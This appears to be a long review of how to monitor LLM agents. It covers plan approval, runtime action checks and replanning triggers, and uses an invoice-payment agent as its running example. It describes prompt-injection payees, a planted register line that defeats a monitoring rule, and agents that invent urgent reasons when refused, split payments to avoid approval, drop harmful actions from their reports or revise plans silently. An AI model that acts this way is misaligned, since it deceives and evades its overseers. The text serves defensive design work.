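If reviewers miss 30 percent of unsafe revisions when they review every revision and 10 percent when they review only those above the threshold, the threshold catches more as long as u, the share of unsafe revisions that fall below it, is under about 22 percent. An organisation can estimate all three numbers by planting unsafe revisions among real ones and counting how many get through. If reviewers miss no more under full review than under the threshold, full review catches at least as many unsafe revisions, and the only reason for a threshold is to save time.

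All three rules assume that the agent submits its revisions and then follows them. When Oota and colleagues did not enforce the plan, most runs departed from it on three of the four benchmarks. A signature on a plan that exists only in the prompt therefore gives little assurance about what the agent will do.

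## Checking each action as it is taken

A check on single actions works the same way whether the agent is following the approved plan, a repaired one or no plan at all. Just before the invoice agent pays, for example, a program between the agent and its tools tests whether the account is verified and blocks the payment if it isn't. Whoever writes this rule doesn't have to predict how the agent will revise its plan.

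Actions can be checked as they are taken because, as *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out, agents affect the outside world through tool calls. A tool call has a name and arguments that a program can read, whereas a model's reasoning is free text. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a guarantee based on such checks. First, every call that matters has to pass through the check, which isn't the case if an agent can also reach the bank through an unchecked command line. Second, the facts the check uses have to match the real world, which they don't if the supplier register contains a fraudster's account number.

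### Blocking an action before it is too late

Some actions break no rule themselves but can lead to a state from which an agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a later violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield for programs that learn by trial and error. The shield is a separate program, computed in advance, that blocks any such action.

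The computation needs a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The rule is written as an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them, where some states mean that the rule is broken. The model lists what could happen after each action. Together they define a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment responds with any outcome the model allows. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does.

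Take the rule that no money may go to an unverified account. Suppose the agent puts payments in a queue, the bank may send the queue at any moment, and the agent can't withdraw a payment. Three states are enough:

- Clear: the queue contains no payment to an unverified account.
- Exposed: the queue contains such a payment.
- Broken: the bank has sent it.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
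|---|---|---|
| Clear | Look up an account | Clear |
| Clear | Queue a payment to a verified account | Clear |
| Clear | Queue a payment to an unverified account | Exposed, Broken |
| Exposed | Look up the account | Clear, Exposed, Broken |
| Exposed | Wait | Exposed, Broken |

The computation works backwards from Broken, which is lost. Exposed is also lost, because the bank may send the queue during either action. Clear has two actions that always lead back to Clear, so it is the only state in the winning region. The shield therefore blocks the one action that leaves Clear, which is queueing a payment to an unverified account. A simpler check, made only when the bank sends the money, would come too late.

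If the agent could withdraw a payment instantly, Exposed would have an action that always leads to Clear, so Exposed would join the winning region. The shield would then let the agent queue the payment as long as the bank couldn't send it in the same step, but the agent's only permitted next action would be to withdraw it. Under what Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference, a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to the rule being broken. In their example, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank through a valve that has to stay open for at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second might flow in while none flows out, so the shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

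The guarantee holds no matter how the learner chooses its actions, but only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Writing such a model is feasible for a payment queue but much harder for an agent that browses the web, where nobody can list everything that might follow a click.

### Rules for language-model agents

Many rule systems for language-model agents are simpler than a shield. They examine the proposed call and decide, without computing where it could lead. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. One of their examples reads:

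```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider. For invoices, a rule could check before each payment whether the account is verified and stop the agent if it isn't.

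Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or drive a car. They wrote rules for dangerous tasks from existing benchmarks and compared the agents' behavior with and without the rules. The rules stopped more than 90 percent of the unsafe code. The robot completed up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Testing a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Rules that ask a person also add the time the person takes to answer.

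These results show that simple rules can stop known dangers with very little delay. They are weaker evidence about unknown dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. Rules that a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote from a tenth of the code examples caught 87 percent of the risky code in the rest. Some of o1's rules were too narrow, covering only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water on a houseplant.

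Progent starts from the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule allows. A language model writes a short list of permitted calls for each task and may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then compares the old and new lists. The system applies a change automatically if it only removes permissions, and otherwise asks for approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with every request for new permissions approved automatically. Task success stayed about the same. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the permissions.

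Only 6 percent of the changes in that test needed approval. This suggests another way to decide which revised plans a person should see. The agent may revise its plan freely within its permissions and has to ask only when a revision needs a new permission. But an invoice agent already has permission to verify and to pay, so it could pay before verifying without asking anyone.

### Harm from permitted actions

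Suppose payments above 5,000 euros need a manager's approval. An agent whose approval request goes unanswered could pay a 6,000-euro invoice in two payments of 3,000 euros. Each payment satisfies the rule, so only a check that adds them up would find the problem. The agent that pays a supplier twice after a ledger failure is similar, because each payment would be acceptable on its own.

A tool call may not contain the information needed to judge whether it should be allowed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two banking runs from AgentDojo that make the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run, the payee is a supplier that appears in the past transactions, while in the other, the account number appears only in an attacker's email. Unless a rule about transfers can use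 what happened earlier in the run, it has to allow both runs or block both.

A rule has to state what makes an action acceptable. Otherwise it can be safe but nearly useless. In one test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but no way to obtain permission to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Ordinary success stayed the same in the telecom tasks, which required no changes to records, so most of the loss came from missing permissions rather than from checking.

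### Rules with memory

A rule with memory can refer to earlier actions and their results. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "once" to ordinary logic. In that notation, the invoice rule is

G(pay(a) → O verified(a)).

G means "at every point in the run" and O means "now or at some earlier point", so the agent may pay account a only after verifying that same account.

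This rule still accepts an old verification after the supplier's bank details have changed. The operator "since", which LeanGuard provides, closes that gap:

G(pay(a) → (¬changed(a) S verified(a))).

The agent may now pay only if it has verified the account and the supplier's details have not changed since. A program can enforce this by storing only one yes-or-no value per account. A successful lookup sets the value to yes, and a change to those details sets it back to no.

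Preventing double payment takes more care, because a payment call can time out without showing whether the money was sent. LeanGuard records each permitted call before the tool runs, and blocks any repeat of a single-use action while the first result is unknown. The supplier may have to wait while someone checks whether the first payment went through, but the agent can't pay twice in the meantime.

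Memory can also help with omissions, such as a payment that the agent never records. MENTOR treats finishing the task as an action and blocks it while a duty remains open. In one set of tests, MENTOR stopped enforcing this rule after 25 calls, so an agent could still finish with a duty undone.

Anand and colleagues derive MENTOR's blocks from a game between agent and environment, much as Alshiekh and colleagues do. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Their system, Agent-C, makes the model write a different call if it starts to write one that would break a rule. Both Agent-C and LeanGuard have been tested on simulated customer service, where an agent must, for example, confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order.

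| System and model | Compliance without and with the system | Task success without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |
| LeanGuard, five Qwen models | At least 33 forbidden calls, none | 72.7%, 68.9% |

Part of Agent-C's gain in task success arises because Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy. The LeanGuard figures are a better guide to the effect of simply refusing an action, which lowered task success by about four percentage points.

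In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, 411 of the 1,702 calls it stopped lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order. A check that kept no record of earlier events would have had no basis for stopping them. But two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's policy accounted for 164 of the 411, so the policy did not require some of these blocks.

### What memory costs

Writing the rules takes more effort than running the checks. Anand and colleagues call MENTOR's added delay negligible, but LeanGuard needed 45 rules in 583 lines of code for 43 tools, and people had to review and correct them. The rules still didn't cover the whole policy. A model judge found a violation in 9.7 percent of customer-service runs without LeanGuard and in 5.6 percent with it. The judge can be wrong, but some of the remaining violations probably concerned requirements that nobody had turned into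 a rule.

Memory also makes the record of past events a target. Kekatos and colleagues compared two rules on recorded banking runs by GPT-4o:

| The rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfers to a payee absent from earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The rule with memory interrupted far fewer ordinary runs but missed some additional attacks. The sample had only 25 ordinary runs, but the rule also removed 75 false alarms in a set of 700 runs by many models.

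Then they planted one line in the agent's data that listed the attacker as a known payee. With that line in place, the rule no longer flagged 94 percent of the runs it had flagged before. They fixed the rule by counting a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. The planted line then never worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An invoice rule needs the same protection, so that it doesn't treat text on an invoice as a register entry just because it looks like one. The fix would not help if an attacker controlled the register.

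Some rules depend on facts that agent logs may not include. None of the three collections of agent runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined for attacks and unsafe behaviour included real timestamps, and AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contained no approvals. A company that wants a rule such as "approved within the last 24 hours" must first log approvals and times.

### A blocked action is a new surprise

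A refused call is unexpected for the agent and may lead it to revise its plan again. Progent's standard refusal even tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. A monitor therefore changes the behaviour it watches. Blocking an action ensures that it doesn't happen, but can make the agent's next actions harder to predict.

Anand and colleagues found that agents reacted in several ways to being refused in a travel-booking task. The user asked for business class on a short flight, which the company allowed only for an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without giving an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. When there was no monitor and the booking tool returned a message that business class required an urgent reason, agents often made one up. In another task, a monitor that used a language model to judge actions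 blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misinterpreted a rule.

What a refusal says affects what the agent does next. MENTOR names a permitted call, such as the same booking in economy, so it doesn't reveal which claim would get the forbidden call allowed. For an invoice agent, "look up this account in the register" is a better message than "payment requires a verified account", which might lead the agent to write "verified" in a field it controls. The monitor should also use the register to determine whether the account is verified, never the agent's statement.

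LeanGuard's tests compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. The more detailed refusal reduced repeated blocked calls and raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. Task success rose for the four smaller models but fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent for the largest. Each task ran only once per condition, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Developers can limit how many times an agent may revise an action after a monitor blocks it. The monitor in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allows at most three proposals from the same state. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a monitor that, once the retries run out, blocks the call permanently and sends the history to a person. An agent that pays invoices could likewise hand an invoice to a clerk after the monitor refuses the payment twice.

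False alarms make this problem worse, because they create surprises in runs where nothing was wrong. Let j be the share of blocks that prevent real harm, and h the share after which the agent does some new harm that no rule covers. If the harms are equally serious, the monitor prevents more harm than it sets off only when

h < j.

Suppose 2 percent of runs contain an unsafe payment, and a rule is as accurate as the payee rule with memory. It would correctly block a payment in 1.4 percent of runs and wrongly block one in 23.5 percent, so j is about 5.6 percent. The monitor would do more harm than good if more than one block in 18 led to a harmful workaround. That threshold isn't reassuring, given how often Jha and colleagues found harmful behaviour after ordinary errors, although a clear refusal may provoke less of it than an unexplained error.

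Replaying old traces through a monitor can estimate j but not h, because the recorded agent never had an action refused. Kekatos and colleagues leave the value of h open for this reason. To measure h, a tester has to run the agent with the monitor on, block some acceptable actions and examine what the agent does next. Results from those runs don't carry over to an agent without a monitor. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a learner trained behind a shield that corrects its actions may keep choosing unsafe ones, since the shield has always replaced them. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

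## Checking the moments at which the agent replans

A manager's approval of the six-step invoice plan covers only those six steps. If the agent then finds that the supplier register is down and writes a different plan, nobody has approved the new one. At that point, a person or a program performs a trigger check, which means looking at what caused the revision and deciding whether the new plan may go ahead.

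One reason to check an agent's work when it replans is that this takes less time than checking everything. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a day, takes six actions on each and revises its plan for one invoice in twenty. At two minutes per check, reviewing every action would take 200 hours a day, reviewing every plan would take 33, and reviewing only the 50 revisions would take less than two. Trouble is also more likely in those 50 runs, because agents do far more harm after an error, as Jha and colleagues found. The reviewer of a revision can also see the old plan, the new plan and the unexpected event that led to the change, while there is still time to reject the new plan.

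This argument depends on plan revisions happening at definite moments and being visible from outside the agent. Both are true of classical planning systems, in which a program tests a written condition and calls the planner when the test fails, but many language-model agents have no such condition.

### Six kinds of trigger

Planning researchers distinguish several conditions that can set off a revision:

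| Trigger | What the monitor tests | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed precondition | Whether the next action is possible now | The register is down when the agent reaches step 3 |
| Missing effect | Whether the last action achieved what it should have | The register returns an empty record |
| Broken causal link | Whether a fact that a later action needs still holds | The supplier changes its bank details while the agent waits for approval |
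| Loss of optimality | Whether the current plan is still the best one | The bank raises its fee, so the supplier's payment portal becomes cheaper |
| Opportunity | Whether something the plan has yet to achieve is already true | A clerk has already matched the invoice |
| Unexplained discrepancy | Whether the world differs from what the agent expected, and why | Somebody replaced the account number in the register yesterday |

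The kind of trigger matters to a reviewer because it affects how much change is justified. If a precondition fails, the agent can't continue as planned. If the plan is only no longer optimal, the agent can still follow it, and an approver may prefer to keep it even though a better plan exists.

### Watching later steps as well as the next one

Many monitors test only the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has to turn on several beacons. No later action depends on a beacon the agent has already turned on, so if an opponent turns it off after the agent has moved on, the agent finishes its plan without noticing that the goal is not met.

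Causal links give a monitor a longer view. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, write each link as a producer, a fact and a consumer, such as (verify, account verified, pay). A monitor can watch that fact from the end of verification until payment. If it also watches the facts that hold at the start, it tests the following before each step of the invoice plan:

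| Before step | Check on the next action | Check on everything the plan still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Verify | details known, register available | details known, register available, invoice matched |
| 4. Get approval | invoice matched | invoice matched, details known, account verified |
| 5. Pay | details known, account verified, payment approved | the same three facts |
| 6. Record | supplier paid | supplier paid |

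Suppose the supplier changes its bank details just after step 3, and approval takes two days. Before step 4, the check on the next action tests only whether the invoice is matched. The invoice is matched, so the agent asks for approval, and the check doesn't raise the alarm until two days later, before step 5. The wider check raises the alarm before step 4. The agent can then verify the new account before asking for approval, so the manager doesn't approve a payment to the old one. The facts in the right-hand column are kernels of the kind that PLANEX computed in 1971, at the start of the field.

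The monitor can raise the early alarm only if it queries the register again, because the agent's own notes will contain "account verified" for the whole two days. It also has to check facts that were true before the plan began, such as the register being available. Borrajo and Veloso's algorithm omits this fact because it lists only facts that an action in the plan produces, so a developer who used that list alone would learn of an outage only at step 3.

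A monitor can also check too much. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe an agent that compares the whole state of the world with its prediction, and so may replan because of mud that isn't on its route. For numbers such as fuel levels, they describe systems that predict a range and raise an alarm only when the value falls outside it. An invoice agent could use a range for approval times, so that it doesn't replan when a manager takes two days instead of one.

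*Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) reports what happens when agents check too little or too much. The agents ran in 1,000 random scenarios in each of two simulated worlds. In one, the agent lit beacons and fires that could go out again. In the other, it built towers while other agents added and removed blocks. Agents that checked only the preconditions of each action, or only its preconditions and effects, failed to reach most of their goals. Agents that kept rechecking the effects of all their earlier actions reached every goal. Agents that rechecked everything they had ever seen also reached every goal, but they needed far more observations.

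The experiments left out monitoring based on what the rest of the plan needs, because that requires a known plan. Rechecking the effects of earlier steps doesn't require one, so it better suits a language-model agent that chooses one step at a time. A program could list what the invoice agent has achieved so far, such as a verified account and an approved payment, and recheck the list without knowing what the agent will do next. It would raise some false alarms, for example if the invoice stopped matching the order after approval, when no remaining step depends on that match.

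### Better plans and lucky breaks

*Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) describes a monitor that checks whether a working plan is still the best one. The planner keeps the alternatives it considered and the facts that each one's cost depends on. When some of those facts change, the monitor recalculates only the costs that depend on them.

Their example is a buyer who can choose between two markets. Suppose the round trip to market 1 costs 10 euros and each item there costs 6, while the round trip to market 2 costs 20 euros and each item there costs 4. Three items cost 28 euros from market 1 and 32 from market 2, so the plan is to use market 1. If the order grows to eight items, the totals become 58 and 52, and the monitor triggers replanning. It does not respond to a price change at a market that no stored plan uses.

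Fritz and McIlraith tested the monitor on 2,574 cases from a shopping problem of this type, each with one altered fact or number. The plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and no longer valid in 105. In the other 684, the monitor warned that a better plan might exist, but a full search found that the old plan was still the best in 340 of them. The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Revisions called for | Of these, unnecessary | Better plans missed |
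|---|---|---|---|
| Replan after every change | 2,574 | 2,125 | 0 |
| Monitor optimality | 789 | 340 | 0 |
| Monitor only whether the plan still works | 105 | 0 | 344 |

Fritz and McIlraith proved that the monitor continues with a plan only when it is still optimal, provided that the monitor's information about the world is accurate. On average, it was about 200 times as fast as replanning. But a reviewer would have more than seven times as many revisions to read as with a check on validity alone, and most of the extra ones would replace a plan that still worked. Fritz and McIlraith had robot football in mind, where the robots observe the field ten times a second and a slightly better plan may decide the game. The owner of an invoice agent could reasonably switch this trigger off.

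Borrajo and Veloso looked for changes that make part of a plan unnecessary. In their example, a robot has to pick up two objects in different rooms. Its plan has six steps: go to the first room, prepare the object, grasp it, and do the same in the second room. After the first step, another agent hands the robot the second object. The monitor detects that the plan's last step is no longer needed, works back along the causal links and removes the last three steps without calling the planner.

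They compared this with replanning after every difference between the expected and the observed state. Constant replanning took up to 100 times as much computation, because the simulated robots saw five new objects or people after each action and most of them had nothing to do with the plan. Constant replanning did find slightly shorter routes. In one of the largest problems, the robot took 103 actions with it and 110 with the monitor.

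Reviewers can easily overlook opportunities because nothing has gone wrong, but opportunities can also lead the agent to drop a safeguard. If an invoice states that the account is already verified and the agent accepts this, it will drop the verification step as unnecessary. A trigger check should therefore include deleted steps, and the reviewer should independently confirm the fact that each deleted step would have established.

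### Surprises that change the goal

The changes described so far leave the goal unchanged. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* introduced a framework for agents that may also change their goals. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, divide the process into four tasks. The agent detects a discrepancy, explains it, may form a new goal in response, and then chooses which of its goals to pursue. Dannenhauer and colleagues give the example of a naval convoy delivering equipment when an escort identifies an unknown contact. The agent could turn the convoy back, or hold it and send escorts to investigate.

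An invoice agent that finds a recently replaced account number might attribute the change to a routine switch of banks or to fraud. If it decides the change is fraud, it may adopt the goal of investigating the supplier and start reading emails unrelated to paying the invoice. Approval to pay an invoice doesn't cover such an investigation, so a person should review any change of goal, even one that alters only a few steps of the plan.

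Powell and colleagues built an agent that asks for this kind of help. It commands ships in a training simulation, and when a surprise doesn't resemble its past cases, it is likely to ask an expert which goal to pursue. A program stood in for the expert. Over 30 practice runs, the agent asked about 11 questions in one scenario and 27 in another. In the first scenario, 90 percent of the questions came in the first ten runs, so the expert soon had few left to answer.

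However, the agent asked mainly when it was unsure, and it could be confident but wrong. The expert could also criticise its choices after each run. Without this criticism, the agent sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made a false assumption early on and never asked about it. A reviewer who sees only the revisions an agent chooses to submit can miss the same kind of error.

### How often an agent should reconsider

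An agent that constantly reconsiders its plan gets less done, but one that never reconsiders will keep pursuing goals that have become pointless. Kinny and Georgeff studied this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time.

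Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the experiment in a richer version of Tileworld, with 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and the fastest. As the world sped up, the advantage grew and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing an opportunity.

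Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack never found a rate of change at which the least committed agent won. The two studies used different versions of the game and different forms of commitment. Pollack's agents screened out new options that conflicted with their current plan, but could still let one through if it was important enough. This would suit an invoice agent, which could ignore most news during a run but always react to a change in the supplier's bank details.

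Tileworld scores measure only what the agent achieves, and the experiments include no people who depend on its plan. When people have approved a plan or arranged other work around it, each revision takes up their time as well as the agent's, which is a reason to reconsider less often than the experiments suggest.

How often an agent looks for surprises is a separate choice from how often it rethinks its plan. Dannenhauer and colleagues varied how often agents looked in faster-changing versions of their two worlds. The agents checked every action as they took it and rechecked the effects of earlier actions at different intervals. They could also check the goal at the end and continue if it wasn't met, so all of them eventually succeeded. The table shows the average number of paid observations as a share of the maximum possible.

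| Earlier effects rechecked | Beacons and fires | Towers |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Every 2 actions | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| Every 5 actions | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Every 10 actions | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Every 20 actions | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Only when the goal seemed complete | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Checking every five actions required the fewest observations in both worlds. With less frequent checks, problems accumulated, so the agent more often reached the end and found that it had to continue. The best interval depends on how fast the world changes, so five is not a general rule.

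These agents could relight a beacon, but an invoice agent can't take back a payment, so a fixed interval isn't enough for it. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats each check as a decision that weighs what the check costs against the value of what it may reveal. That value depends on how likely the precondition is to have failed, what it costs to attempt the action anyway and how good the best alternative is. In the simplest case, a check is worthwhile if

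chance of failure since the last check × loss from acting on a false fact > cost of the check.

If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bank details for a 6,000-euro payment have changed, the expected loss from paying without checking them again is 60 cents. Another call to the register costs much less than that, so the agent should make one just before it pays, whether or not it checks at other times.

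### When a language model judges that it is stuck

A language-model agent often revises its plan because the model judges that the agent is no longer making progress. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes that judgement an explicit step. Its prompt tells the model to consider at each action whether its current path is still the best one, and to call re_plan() if it isn't. In the call, the model must describe the difficulty without proposing a solution. A planning step then writes the new plan, and a separate reviewing agent, using the same model, checks it for three common planning errors before the agent continues.

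This design gives a supervisor a definite moment, a stated reason and a new plan that the agent hasn't started yet, which is much of what a trigger check needs. It also seems to help the agent. On 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, GPT-4.1 answered 96 correctly with the full system, 85 without the replanning function, and 76 with the same agent program but none of PreFlect's additions. These are single runs with a model from 2025, so the exact gains may not carry over to current agents.

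The trigger for replanning can come late. In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on searches and pages that returned errors or irrelevant results, then called for a new approach at step 15 and turned to archived copies. PreFlect also forces a plan update at steps 6 and 12 if the agent hasn't made one in the preceding steps, so the agent must have updated its plan at least twice during those 14 steps without making progress. A record of plan updates would have made it look as if the agent was adapting.

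The new plan at step 15 was flawed too. It called for downloading an image of the archived page, which the agent's browsing tool couldn't do. The reviewing agent noticed this and changed the plan so that the agent would read the page's source code instead, where it found the answer. A trigger check that tested only whether the agent had good reason to replan would have missed the flaw.

Sending every doubtful revision to a person might save little work, because the reviewing agent flagged a critical error in 74 percent of the plans it checked. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of those flags were correct.

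### Silent revisions and empty announcements

The greatest weakness of trigger checks is that an agent may change course without announcing it. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from a plan when nothing enforces it. For example, an invoice agent that pays last year's account because the register is down may never call a replanning function, so no trigger check would run.

An agent may also announce a new approach and then repeat the step that failed. The weaker models in AGNI's tests often detected that something had changed but retried what had already failed. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent found at step 4 that Wikipedia blocked its browsing tool, and tried the tool there again at step 13. Approving such a plan takes up a person's attention without changing what the agent does.

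An observer can look for revisions in three places, each with its own errors:

| Evidence | Revisions it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statements | Changes the agent doesn't mention | Announcements that change nothing |
| Departures of the actions from the plan | Changes within a loosely worded step | Harmless reordering; skipping a step that somebody has already done |
| Errors from the environment | Revisions after an opportunity, a better offer or an empty record | Brief faults that the agent overcomes by trying again |

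An agent's statements about its revisions are the easiest evidence to collect, and the only kind that includes a reason. But reviewers who rely on them can stop only the revisions that the agent announces. If it announces 70 percent of its unsafe revisions and reviewers stop 90 percent of those, 37 percent still go ahead. Perfect reviewers would reduce that only to 30 percent. The agent may also leave out the revisions that matter most, since the agents that Jha and colleagues studied often left harmful actions out of their final reports.

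Actions that depart from an agent's plan can reveal a change that the agent doesn't mention. *A Plan Optimality Monitoring Approach to Detect Commitment Abandonment* deals with an agent that has promised a result to others and then switches to actions from a different plan. After each action, the observer estimates how far the agent is from the promised goal and tracks landmarks, which are facts or actions that every successful plan must include. An action that brings the agent no closer to the goal or a landmark is probably not part of an efficient plan for that goal.

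After the invoice agent has read and matched the invoice, four steps remain. If it then opens last year's payments, four steps still remain, so the observer has a reason to look closer. If it instead gets approval before it verifies the account, three steps remain and the method raises no alarm. This is correct because the table of preconditions allows this order, but a simple comparison with the planned order would have raised an alarm. The method misses the change if the agent telephones the supplier instead of using the register and both count as verification, because the number of remaining steps falls by one either way.

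The method can also flag ordinary behaviour as a broken commitment. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Monitoring Plan Optimality using Landmarks and Domain-Independent Heuristics*, point out that agents depart from the best plan when they optimise imperfectly or alternate between unrelated tasks. An agent that switches back and forth between two invoices would seem to abandon each of them repeatedly. The method also assumes that the observer sees every action and has a formal description of the possible actions, which few language-model agents have. A model that judges plan adherence can replace the method, but it may raise many doubtful alarms, as Jia and colleagues' judge did.

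Errors come from outside the agent, so a program can record them regardless of what the agent writes. An error shows that the agent had a reason to revise its plan, but not that it did. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that checking only for errors also misses surprises that look like normal output.

A tester can measure all three for a particular agent by causing the surprises. For example, the tester could run the invoice agent 60 times with the register down and 60 times without a fault, and have people mark the first action in each run that belongs to a different plan. The tester can then count how many revisions each kind of evidence missed and how many alarms it raised in runs with no revision. The number of actions between the revision and the alarm matters just as much, because the alarm is too late if the agent pays in that interval.

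None of these studies compares trigger checks with checks on plans and on single actions in the same runs. Fritz and McIlraith compared their monitor with constant replanning, Dannenhauer and colleagues compared ways of observing the world, and Wang and colleagues compared an agent with and without a replanning step. The case for trigger checks therefore rests on calculations like the one with 50 revisions among 6,000 actions, and it depends on the assumption that a reviewer would see all 50.

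A developer can make that assumption safer by having the surrounding program refuse every action that isn't in the current plan, so that the agent has to submit a revision before it can do anything else. The program can also compare the new plan with the calls that have already failed, and send it back if it repeats one without a reason, such as the end of an outage. Both measures need precisely worded steps, such as "look up this account number in the supplier register" instead of "verify the account".

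## Combining the checks and auditing a run in which the plan changed

Suppose a manager approves the six-step invoice plan, and the supplier register then stops responding at step 3. The agent searches its inbox, finds an email from the supplier with bank details, and marks the account as verified. It asks for approval to pay, pays, records the payment and reports that the task is complete.

The approved plan was sound, and the agent has permission both to read email and to pay. The run lost only the causal link from verification to payment. The approved plan required the account number to match the register, but the number used in the run came from a message that a fraudster could have written.

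### How the error gets past each check

| Check | What it examines | Result | Small change that would catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review before the run | The six original steps | Pass | Validate every revision too, and accept only the register or a telephone call as verification |
| Rule on single actions | An email search, then a payment | Pass | Before payment, require a successful lookup of that same account |
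| Review of announced revisions | Nothing, if the agent announces no change | No alarm | Treat a failed lookup as a trigger, and hold the payment until someone has reviewed the new plan |
| Limit on plan distance | One action dropped, one added | Pass, if the limit is 2 | Also stop any revision that breaks a listed causal link |
| Check on the outcome | Supplier paid, payment recorded | Pass | Compare the account with the register once it is back |

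The compliance score that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues use would not reveal the problem either. If the failed lookup counts as an attempt at verification, all six planned steps appear in order, along with one extra step, and the score is (1 × 1 × 6/7)^(1/3) = 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the run in which the agent stopped safely and called a clerk.

Of the changes in the table, the payment rule depends least on the agent's cooperation, but it stops the agent only at step 5, after the manager has spent time on an approval. A trigger on the failed lookup works at step 3, when the agent can still wait or ask a clerk to telephone the supplier. However, a trigger that responds only to errors would miss an empty record from the register, which the payment rule would catch.

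All of this depends on the agent being unable to loosen the definition of verification, so the surrounding program should set "account verified" itself, based on the register's response or a clerk's entry.

Comparing the account with the register afterwards happens too late to save the money, but it takes little time and shows how often the other checks miss a wrong account.

### An illustrative workload

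This calculation uses assumed figures. A company runs the agent 10,000 times a month, with six actions in each run, so checking every action takes 60,000 checks. If 2 percent of the checks raise a false alarm, reviewers receive 1,200 false alarms a month. If a surprise makes the agent revise its plan in 5 percent of runs, it does so in 500 runs a month. If it leaves a fifth of those revisions unannounced, reviewers miss 100 of them.

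Suppose also that the agent pays an unverified account in one of every five runs with a surprise and one of every 60 other runs, the same rates as in the earlier example of a blocked-route test. That makes 100 unverified payments after a surprise and about 158 without one. At two minutes per item, the options compare as follows:

| What people review | Items a month | Hours a month | Unverified payments they could stop |
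|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan before the run | 10,000 | 333 | None, if every submitted plan includes verification |
| Alarms from a check on every action | 1,458 | 49 | 258 |
| Alarms from a check on payments only | 458 | 15 | 258 |
| Announced revisions | 400 | 13 | 80 |

The rows on alarms count both real and false alarms, and assume that the check uses the payment rule with memory. The last row assumes that the agent announces unsafe revisions as often as safe ones, which may be optimistic.

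Checking only payments stops as many unverified payments as checking every action, and takes less than a third of the time, because payment is the irreversible step.

The surprise rate determines how much time people spend reading revisions. At 15 percent, they would have 1,200 announced revisions to read, which equals the number of false alarms from checking every action. At 1 percent, they would have 80, which would take less than three hours a month, so the company would have little reason to skip them.

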